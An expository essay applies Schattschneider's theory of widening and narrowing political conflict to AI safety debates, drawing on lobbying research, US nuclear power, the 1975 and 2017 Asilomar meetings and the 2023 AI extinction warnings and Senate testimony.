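# How AI Safety Debates Move Between Expert Settings, the Public and Legislatures

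## The theory of widening and narrowing a political fight

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether from a faulty product or from a system its operators can no longer control. Researchers debate it at conferences, companies test their models in private, and standards committees write technical rules that few outsiders read. The same arguments also appear in open letters, newspapers, legislatures and election campaigns. Taking part in a technical venue, such as a standards committee, depends on expertise, and experts judge the arguments by their own standards. Anyone may take part in a public arena, such as an election. The people in the two settings differ, often mean different things by "safety", and do not always reach the same result.

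Political scientists have a general theory that the side ahead in a political fight keeps it small and technical, while the side behind brings in more people. E. E. Schattschneider made the classic statement of this theory in a 1957 address to the American Political Science Association and a 1960 book. Much of the later work extends the argument or tries to test it.

### Why the losing side calls in the crowd

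Schattschneider (1957) argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* that any change in the number of people involved in a conflict changes the balance between the sides. In his example, Tom and Dick are in a conflict, and once Harry steps in, it becomes a different conflict no matter what Harry does. Schattschneider called the number and identity of the people involved the scope of conflict. Anyone who can keep a fight narrow enough knows the balance of forces, and therefore the result, in advance.

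In *The Semisovereign People*, Schattschneider (1960) argues that every fight has a few people at its center and an audience around them, and that as likely as not "the audience determines the outcome of the fight". The audience is many times larger than the group fighting, is never really neutral, and is most unlikely to reinforce both sides equally. A forecast based on the strength of the original contestants is therefore close to worthless.

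Some arithmetic makes the point sharper than Schattschneider did. Suppose that strength is a head count, with $L$ people on the leading side, $T$ on the trailing side and $N$ bystanders who all join. If a share $p$ of the newcomers goes to the trailing side, that side wins when

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{L-T}{2N}.$$

If eight people oppose four and ten bystanders join, the trailing side needs more than 70% of the bystanders to win a majority. If a hundred join, it needs more than 52%, and if ten thousand join, it needs barely more than half. The original two-to-one lead matters less as more people join. Although real influence is not just a matter of numbers, the calculation shows that the whole argument depends on the trailing side expecting bystanders to lean its way, at least slightly.

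The winning side in a conflict has no reason to involve more people. In Schattschneider's view, its best strategy is to keep the dispute out of the public domain altogether, so that no public authority can intervene. Appeals to privacy, free enterprise and local control help keep conflicts private, while appeals to equality, justice and free speech help widen them. One school board in his book limited conflict by holding its discussions in private and announcing only its decisions. Losers in a private conflict turn to government when they find their defeat intolerable. They can also take a local dispute to a higher level of government. Moving a quarrel from a village of 1,000 people to a state of 3.5 million multiplies its scope by 3,500.

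Which side bystanders favor depends on what they think the fight is about. In the book's chapter on the displacement of conflicts, Schattschneider drew a circle for the political universe and two lines across it, AB and CD. Each line is a possible division of the same people into two camps, and a shift from one line to the other turns some allies into opponents. For example, a pesticide dispute interests farmers and chemists when it is about crop yields, but it interests the general public when it is about cancer. This is why Schattschneider said in the 1957 address that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Redefinition can fail because conflicts compete for attention. Schattschneider thought the greatest danger to any conflict was a bigger, unrelated one that drew the public away.

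### How an issue reaches a larger public

In *Participation in American Politics* (1972), Roger Cobb and Charles Elder described how a dispute spreads from its participants through a series of wider publics. The closest are people who identify with one of the contestants. Next come groups who care about that particular issue, then the minority of citizens who follow public affairs in general, and finally the mass public, who notice only the largest disputes, and only briefly. Cobb and Elder argued that an issue spreads more easily if it is loosely defined, seems to affect many people, will matter for a long time, has no obvious precedent to settle it, and requires no technical knowledge to follow. The last condition explains much of issue containment, the work of keeping a dispute among its present participants, because persuading others that a question is technical shuts out most of the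 public.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones connected this to institutions. They call the common understanding of a policy its "image" and a body with authority to decide on it, such as a legislature, an agency or a court, a "venue". In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they planned to follow eight issues across the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking and car safety, through press coverage, congressional records and stock indices. They argued that an industry with a favorable image builds institutions around itself, with a small circle of companies and friendly officials running the policy with little interference. Such circles can last for decades and then fall apart quickly.

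Different venues are receptive to different images of the same issue. A court will hear that an agency broke its own procedures, and a health committee will hear about illness. Critics who change an issue's image therefore gain a hearing in a new venue, which spreads the new image and opens the next venue. Baumgartner and Jones added that issues also expand when the public is enthusiastic about a new technology, which Schattschneider's picture of losers calling for help leaves out. An industry first gets its friendly institutions in these periods.

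### US nuclear power

Baumgartner and Jones's fullest example was civilian nuclear power. Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on nuclear materials in 1946 and opened the field to private companies in 1954. A single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and licensed reactors. Congress assigned the subject to a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and in 1951, according to the trade journal Power Magazine, the Senate gave three members of that committee seats on its appropriations committee for all atomic matters. Nuclear power's favorable public image suited this arrangement. According to Baumgartner and Jones, Americans in 1955 were convinced that atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later they were just as convinced that it was dangerous.

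The critics were visibly behind even before the outcome was known. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up*, a report from the time, followed a citizens' study group that was fighting one plant and faced a network of the commission, the Joint Committee, utilities, banks and fuel suppliers. The group expected the licensing board to approve the plant, but the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 gave opponents grounds to appeal because it required federal agencies to weigh environmental effects. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the commission's rules fell short of the act, and the commission had to rebuild its licensing procedure.

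Treating nuclear power as an environmental issue also gave the states a role. Federal law reserved radiation safety for the federal government, but it shared responsibility for environmental protection with the states, according to an article from the Cato Institute. States that opposed reactors therefore had reason to object on grounds other than radiation. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted that the state's purpose was economic.

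By then the old policy circle had broken up. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, separating promotion from regulation, and dissolved the Joint Committee in 1977. In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) called this kind of change "subsystem collapse", a reorganization that lets interests unfriendly to an industry intrude on its policy in critical ways. Utilities stopped ordering reactors at the end of the 1970s.

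The critics were only partly responsible for that. *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (Cohen, 1979) examined a sample of plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had a major effect on licensing and on costs. Cohen traced the effect to regulators' inability to settle how much risk society should accept. Engineers have no special authority over that question of values, which may be why public participation had such influence in a technical venue. But electricity demand also slowed after the 1973 oil shock, and construction costs rose for other reasons as well. The critics also began in licensing boards and courts, which are small, expert bodies, rather than with a mass movement at the ballot box, so much of the widening added institutions before it added large numbers of people.

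### Choosing a venue, and staying quiet

Seeking out the venue most likely to decide in one's favor is known as venue shopping, and the phrase suggests a careful buyer. Sarah Pralle doubted that. In a 2003 article on Canadian forest policy she followed environmental groups that had made little headway in British Columbia and took their campaign abroad, to the customers of the province's timber companies. Pralle found more trial and error than calculation. Groups learned from their failures, and they chose some venues because these suited the group's own identity and needs. (Advocates can also attach a new issue to an established policy field such as insurance or policing, a move called subsystem shopping.)

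Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the side that usually wins. Culpepper compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers generally got the rules they wanted as long as voters paid little attention. When few people follow a subject, ministers and journalists rely on managers' expertise, and politicians gain no votes by opposing managers. When voters start to care, politicians have a reason to compete for their votes, and expertise gives managers less influence. Business therefore has a reason to favor technical venues regardless of whether the technical arguments are good.

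### The hypothesis and its rivals

The theory contains two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The first, about behavior, is that the leading side tries to narrow a dispute and the trailing side tries to widen it. The second, about outcomes, is that widening helps the trailing side. The first claim would be weakened if a leading side went public when nothing appeared to threaten its lead, or if a trailing side preferred to keep the dispute quiet.

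Both claims are uninformative if "ahead" means "the side that went on to win". *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008), a study of Washington lobbying, avoids this by defining each side by its stance on the policy in force at the start of the congressional session or, for a regulation, the calendar year. Defenders wanted to keep that policy, and challengers wanted any change to it. Defenders are ahead because inaction gives them what they want. In AI disputes the policy in force has often been the absence of a binding rule, which puts developers who oppose regulation ahead. Once a law passes, developers who want to change it become the challengers.

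The rule can mislead when change is about to go through. Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues (2006), in *Goals, Salience, and the Nature of Advocacy*, described how Congress came close to permanently banning taxes on Internet sales in the late 1990s, while few people were watching. Shopkeepers with physical stores then mobilized along with state and county governments, and Congress settled for a temporary moratorium. These opponents of a permanent ban were defending the existing position, so the rule puts them ahead, but they were about to lose and mobilized as a losing side would. It is therefore also necessary to establish what result the participants expected from the deciding body before anyone widened the fight. Where that differs from the rule's answer, the expected result is the better guide to behavior.

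Three other explanations compete with the hypothesis. Ken Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998) finds that interest groups are more likely to appeal to the public, instead of working only through private meetings with officials, when their position is already popular. An appeal to the public is partly a signal to legislators that voters care, and a group with few supporters has little to signal. Schattschneider's account is similar in that the formula above also requires bystanders who lean toward the side making the appeal. The two accounts differ on a side that is both ahead and popular, which has reason to go public under Kollman's account and to stay quiet under Schattschneider's.

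Another possibility is that the scope of the fight doesn't matter, and each side simply goes to the friendliest venue, wide or narrow. The nuclear critics' use of courts fits this explanation about as well as it fits the theory of widening. If a losing side moved from a legislature to a small expert body, that would support the venue explanation over the theory of widening. The remaining alternative is that widening depends on money. Public campaigns are expensive, so perhaps rich groups widen fights whether they are winning or losing, while poor groups can't afford to.

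### What tests outside AI have found

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues ran the broadest test in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), using the same data as Hojnacki and colleagues. Most earlier research had chosen famous fights. This team instead sampled organizations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the Medicare fees of clinical social workers. The team interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002, identified 214 sides across these issues, and tracked every issue for four years.

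The evidence on behavior supports the hypothesis, though the percentages are modest. Among challengers, 22% organized a public relations campaign and 22% tried to mobilize the general public, compared with 8% and 12% of defenders. Defenders did more than challengers in only a few activities, chiefly circulating research, testifying at hearings and talking to agency officials, which are typical of people who prefer an expert setting. The real gap is probably wider, because the sample excludes defenders who felt so safe that they never mobilized. Still, more than three-quarters of challengers ran no public campaign. If a group calls on its members and they fail to respond, opponents will conclude that nobody cares. One lobbyist for science education counted up to a million people in the allied associations but in the end asked roughly 7,000 activists to write letters.

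Defenders kept trying to contain disputes even after the disputes became prominent. On the third of issues with the most press and congressional coverage, Hojnacki and colleagues found that 33% of defenders mobilized their own members, compared with 66% of challengers, and that defenders held press conferences half as often. One finding suggests that tactics depend more on how secure a policy is than on whether a group is defending it. After George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton in 2001, Clinton-era policies looked vulnerable, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders and challengers no longer differed in their use of widening tactics.

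The claim about outcomes does less well. Hojnacki and colleagues compared results after two years on the third of issues with the least coverage and the third with the most:

| Result after two years | Least coverage | Most coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders who got all they wanted | 75.0% | 62.1% |
| Defenders who got nothing | 20.8% | 34.5% |
| Challengers who got all they wanted | 14.3% | 23.6% |
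| Challengers who got nothing | 74.3% | 72.7% |

The differences are in the direction Schattschneider expected, but the groups are small. On the obscure issues, 18 of 24 defending sides fully succeeded, compared with 18 of 29 on the prominent ones. Chance could easily produce both that gap and the challengers' gain. Almost three in four challengers on prominent issues still got nothing. Across the whole sample, Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation between an issue's prominence and policy change (0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four), and in six issues out of ten the policy had not changed at all by the end. Causation may also run the other way, since reporters and legislators pay attention when they sense that something is about to happen. The study cannot separate these possibilities because it compared different issues at different levels of attention instead of following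 one issue as attention to it grew.

Its evidence on business agrees with Culpepper's. On the obscure issues, 46% of the defending sides were made up almost entirely of business interests, compared with 21% on the prominent ones.

Among the rival explanations, money predicted victory poorly. A side's combined resources had only a weak and statistically insignificant relation to whether it won. The richer side won about half the time, according to Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine, largely because wealthy groups tend to face other wealthy groups. Richer sides did work on more prominent issues, so money may buy attention without buying the result. Earlier spending may also have shaped existing policy, an advantage that a study of attempts to change that policy would miss. The evidence fits Kollman's explanation better. Lobbyists told Baumgartner and colleagues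 that they hesitated to mobilize their supporters unless an issue had a real chance of moving, which suggests they considered the audience as much as who was losing. The study is least informative about whether groups seek the friendliest venue, because its sample favored issues with some link to Congress and probably undercounted those handled only by courts or agencies.

### Four questions for any dispute

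The hypothesis can be checked against a single dispute with four questions, if the answers come in this order:

1. Who was ahead? The evidence is the policy in force and the result that participants expected, both at a date before the dispute widened.
2. Who widened or narrowed it, and by what means? A count of participants is not enough. Hojnacki and colleagues found 29 major players on screening newborns for hearing loss, none of them opposed, and only eight on the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site, a quarrel that reached two presidential campaigns. It matters who the newcomers were, and whether they disagreed with the people already there.
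3. How did the frame change? A frame is a way of describing an issue that says what the problem is, who is responsible and what would solve it. The thing to look for is whether a new description came before the new participants or after them.
4. What resulted? The comparison is with what each side wanted at the start. Congress did pass something on Internet taxes, but the people who had asked for a permanent ban did not get it.

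## Scientists setting their own rules at Asilomar, 1975 and 2017

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. The technique, recombinant DNA, let them copy genes inside bacteria, but some feared that a laboratory might accidentally create a new disease. No law covered the experiments, which favored the biologists who wanted to do them. But the people who raised the alarm were also biologists, and some had been planning these experiments themselves.

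### The pause and the 1975 meeting

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the alarm over gene splicing to Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. In 1971 Mertz told a summer course that she intended to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the work. Two years later, researchers at a conference heard that colleagues could now easily splice DNA from different sources. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

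In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) or to other viral DNA. The committee also proposed an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, to write guidelines. Many scientists disliked the pause, but Berg (2004) recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed it.

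The meeting took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media, in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. Berg drew up the final invitation list. The journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended, and the organizers wanted the academy to forbid copying of the tapes.

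The organizers kept the discussion to safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg later defended this on the ground that those possibilities were still far off, while the experiments were about to begin. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a website critical of genetic engineering, said the focus was "on the means, not the ends". The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. One of the few non-scientists at Asilomar brought many of the leaders back 25 years later. According to that participant's account in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the consensus at the reunion was that the original meeting had succeeded only because the organizers had restricted it to safety.

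Lawyers had one evening at the 1975 meeting to address the scientists. They told them that the public would insist on a say, and one lawyer described negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that the scientists then "stiffened their resolve to close ranks" and show the world that they could finish what they had begun. The lawyers may not have intended that effect. Fredrickson directed the NIH during the dispute and had good reason to present the scientists well, so this admission is somewhat more credible.

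On the last morning, Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, proposed resuming work with appropriate safeguards, and an overwhelming majority voted in favor by a show of hands. Only four or five people voted against the organizers' full statement, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the original call for a pause. The next day, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

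The NIH turned these rules into detailed guidelines, released on June 23, 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, each type of experiment received two ratings. The physical rating ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, through P3, a laboratory under negative air pressure, to P4, with airlocks and exit showers. The biological rating, from EK1 to EK3, described how well the bacteria could survive an escape. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A biologist could look up an experiment's ratings and check whether the laboratory met them. The dispute over recombinant DNA had become one about containment levels, which only specialists could debate with any confidence.

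### Critics take the question to the city council

Some biologists objected to this arrangement from the start. On the third day at Asilomar, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group of scientists. Its signers, who included the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and they wanted the pause to continue until the public could take part. Participants never formally discussed the letter. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff attacked the next step, which was to let the agency that paid for most of the research also regulate it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he saw this as an irreconcilable conflict of interest, an objection that could also have been made to the Atomic Energy Commission.

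Berg replied that the scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the problem themselves, against their own interest, and by letting reporters watch. This is partly fair, since no outsider had forced the pause on them. But reporters could inform the public only after the vote, and Berg conceded that the participants had a stake in not leaving "the rules for conducting the research to be set by others". Press coverage had also widened the dispute, regardless of what the scientists wanted. Time's *Doomsday* described a burst of scare headlines after Asilomar, and two months later Senator Edward Kennedy held a first hearing on the new genetics.

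The debate widened further in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. After a local weekly newspaper published an exposé, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for June 23, 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Vellucci talked about Frankenstein, and Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, told the council that the last people he would trust with his health were scientists who publicly declared the work perfectly safe. The audience overflowed the chamber, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers for both sides. After a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, later extended by three months.

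The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to decide who would sit on it. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral members, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and few of them were undecided. He instead gave the job of judging the dispute to residents, who belonged to what Schattschneider called the audience. They included a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nun who worked for a hospital.

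The residents questioned experts for about five months and then sided mostly with the researchers. They recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, and the council agreed 9–0 on February 7, 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to test their organisms for antibiotic resistance and monitor workers for signs of escaped bacteria. It banned any work that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment and set fines of $200 a day. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, in the student newspaper, Mayor Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed, and he then voted for the ordinance while filing an affidavit against it. Another councilor thought a ban was pointless because scientists would do the work "in their basements in Belmont", the next town.

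The opponents had gained a larger audience, a six-month delay and, according to Cambridge Day, the first local ordinance on genetic experimentation in the country. Their strongest demand still failed because the newcomers did not side with them. The hearings may have helped the industry. David Clem, a councilor at the time who later developed real estate for biotechnology companies, told the broadcaster GBH that sending the issue to a board took it away from grandstanding politicians and "neutralized it by slowing things down". Phillip Sharp, a co-founder of Biogen, recalled in GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) that settled rules removed a lot of uncertainty for the company. King, on the other side, wanted stronger rules but considers the ones that passed a step forward for public health.

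### Why the NIH kept control

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first, which would have replaced local rules with temporary federal ones. Researchers were ahead in the dispute but feared a patchwork of town ordinances, so they wanted a national law chiefly to stop the dispute from spreading. More ambitious bills soon overtook this one. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported at the time that Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine violators up to $10,000 a day.

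None of the bills passed. Some members of Congress wanted strict penalties, some trusted scientists to govern themselves and some preferred to leave the matter to local governments. The deadlock favored the NIH because its guidelines were already in force. Biologists also lobbied, and Watson campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the dispute. In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright titled her chapter on 1977 and 1978 "Derailing Legislation" and one of its parts "Biomedical Research as an 'Affected Industry'".

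The NIH could also revise guidelines more quickly than Congress could amend a law, and new evidence soon gave it reason to. A 1977 conference at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous pathogen, and from January 1979 the NIH relaxed the rules for experiments with it. The agency had also opened its advisory committee's meetings to the public and published the transcripts. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked it to add lay members and a lay chairman to the committee. Fredrickson agreed reluctantly, fearing that they would not follow the science, but later decided that they had calmed the politics. The NIH kept control of the rules partly because it shared some of that control with people outside the field.

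Above all, the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support from anyone who broke the rules, which gave most researchers a strong reason to comply. Enforcement was far from perfect, and Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. Private companies did not depend on NIH grants, although Cambridge applied the guidelines to every laboratory in the city regardless of who funded it.

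Even so, some of the scientists regretted giving the warning. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations magazine. Schattschneider's theory can explain the regret, since the biologists had been free to do as they liked until their own warning drew in outsiders. It has more trouble explaining why they gave the warning. Nobody outside the field was threatening them in 1974, and they seem to have gone public because they were unsure whether the experiments were safe. A theory based on who is winning has little room for that motive.

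### Asilomar again, for artificial intelligence

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, using some of the methods of the 1975 meeting. More than 100 researchers and others attended. The institute describes its conferences as invite-only. The meeting followed one in Puerto Rico in 2015, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). Many of the speakers came from the same small research community.

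AI safety was a specialist subject then, as the talks reflected. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spoke about how the problem of controlling an AI system affects strategies for governing the technology. His colleague Owain Evans presented work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. He addressed the problem that people are often ignorant or inconsistent, so their behavior is a poor guide to their goals.

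The organizers began by collecting ideas from existing reports on AI and condensing them into a list of principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they surveyed the attendees before the conference and heavily revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several versions of the same one. The organizers then polled everyone on each version and kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported, which left 23 principles.

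Requiring 90% agreement lets any group larger than a tenth of the room block a principle, which tends to remove the points people disagree about. Signers can still interpret the remaining principles differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with a principle against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He worried much more about lost jobs and terrorists.

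The AI researchers chose a much wider agenda than the biologists' narrow one. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover research funding, privacy, shared prosperity, autonomous weapons and superintelligence, including the ethical and military questions that Berg's committee had set aside. They are also far less exact than the biologists' rules. Developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but the list does not specify the standards or who would judge whether a developer has cut corners. Systems that improve or copy themselves must be under "strict safety and control measures", which the list does not describe. A laboratory can test whether one bacterium in 100 million survives, but it has no comparable way to check whether it has met the AI principles.

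Signing the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles committed nobody to anything enforceable, since they had no deadlines, inspections or penalties. The two meetings used similar methods to reach a consensus among experts, but the NIH made the biologists' 1975 consensus a condition of their funding. No funder did the same for the AI principles, which were published online. Companies paid for much of the leading AI research themselves, so even a government agency that liked the principles could not have imposed them on that research by withholding grants.

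The 2017 Asilomar principles eventually collected 5,720 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute calls them among the most influential in AI governance. That claim is hard to check, and even if the principles influenced later documents, they may not have changed what developers do. The institute later turned to a much larger audience. Its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems drew 31,810 signatures, and a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence drew more than 106,000.

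In 2017, the people who wanted limits on AI developers were the challengers, yet they started with a closed meeting instead of a public campaign. One possible reason comes from Kollman, who argues that an appeal to the public achieves little when few people outside the field care about the issue yet. They also needed the developers to take part, and industry researchers might not have come to a protest.

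### The comparison with AI at fifty

In 2004, Berg doubted that the 1975 model would work for later disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells and genetically modified crops. He argued that Asilomar had succeeded because scientists raised the alarm themselves and reached a decision before lasting opposition had formed. He thought newer controversies involved economic self-interest and clashes of deeply held values that no conference could settle. That description fits AI at least as well as it fits genetically modified crops.

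His contrast is too flattering to the 1975 meeting, however. Yi points out that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA techniques in November 1974, during the pause and three months before the meeting, and that Berg knew of the effort. Because commercial interests were already present, the NIH's power over funding looks more important to the result than the scientists' impartiality. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the politics of biotechnology, argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that Asilomar's main legacy was an approach in which scientists govern themselves, rather than the rules it produced, and that people now hold up this approach as a model to copy.

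In February 2025 more than 300 people, about twice as many as in 1975, met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* describes a broader group than the original and an agenda that included AI and biological weapons. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that people now ask whether each powerful new technology, including AI, is "another Asilomar moment". The broader attendance did not satisfy everyone. Kosmehl (2025), *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, a report by a campaigner who attended as one of 50 "Next Generation Leaders", is subtitled "Move fast, don't ask questions". The participants produced 27 "entreaties" on the governance of biotechnology, which Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* presents as a reference for scholars, policymakers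 and the public.

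## The 2023 warnings about extinction and the summits that followed

Few people outside the field noticed the principles that researchers agreed on at Asilomar in 2017. The audience for debates about AI safety became much larger after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between March and May 2023, scientists and company heads made three public appeals about the dangers of advanced AI. No American law then limited how powerful a model a company could train, so developers had the advantage in the dispute over regulation. Some of them joined the appeals anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading side keeps a dispute small.

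### Three appeals in ten weeks

The first appeal came on March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter also argued that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which openly invited Schattschneider's audience to join the fight.

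The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the heads of several nonprofits. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. The parallel is loose, because the biologists had paused their own experiments, while most signers of the letter were asking others to stop. In *1,100+ notable signatories just signed an open letter*, Loizos found engineers from Meta and Google, an electrician and an esthetician among the early names. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed, but nobody had from OpenAI or from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded to build safer AI. Someone shared the letter before its release date, and a few people added false names.

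On May 16 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording in which a clone of his voice read a speech written by ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023). Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the pause letter, also testified (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful systems (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023), and said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train such models, including his own (GeekWire, 2023). The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), includes letters from an engineers' association, a rival developer and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union.

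The last of the three appeals was the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on May 30 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to open up discussion and let experts who took the danger seriously see how many others did. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern machine learning, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

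The March letter would have stopped the most valuable work at a handful of firms for half a year, and the heads of the leading firms did not sign it. They did sign the May sentence, which sets no deadline or rule and names no one who must act.

No company paused. Six months later Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom". The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) pointed instead to congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. Marcus was less impressed and wrote, "No new laws have passed." The appeals had put the subject on the agenda, but governments and companies had not adopted any of the signers' specific demands.

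### Why the companies went public

The companies' position looked secure in Congress but less so elsewhere. On the day of Altman's testimony, Fortune reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. But European lawmakers were already writing them, and American agencies had promised to act against AI products that broke existing consumer and civil rights laws. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of a policy behave much like challengers once it looks vulnerable. The hypothesis therefore fits the companies if their leaders expected some kind of regulation, but not if they felt safe.

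The simplest explanation is that the signers were frightened. Hinton and Bengio were not selling a model, and many of the other academics had little to gain. Executives could also be sincere and still keep building, since a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals without making anyone safer. The Future of Life Institute suspected that the laboratories would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to take one. On this account, the companies were ahead of the regulators but competition kept them from slowing down, and a government rule that bound all of them would have let them do so.

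Sincere executives in that position should welcome binding rules when a legislature offers them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Altman testified that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later his company lobbied against what the group calls a minor safety provision. The lobbying weakens the idea that Altman mainly wanted a rule that would bind everyone, though he could have sincerely favored regulation and still disliked a particular bill.

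Another explanation is that the companies wanted to shape rules they thought were coming. A license requirement would have burdened OpenAI, but it would also have made it harder for new companies to catch up. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that the warnings steered officials toward weak rules. It cites European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who repeated the wording of the May statement in September 2023 and seconds later praised voluntary rules that big companies had designed. An essay in The Wire Science adds that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice than dealing with the harm AI products already cause.

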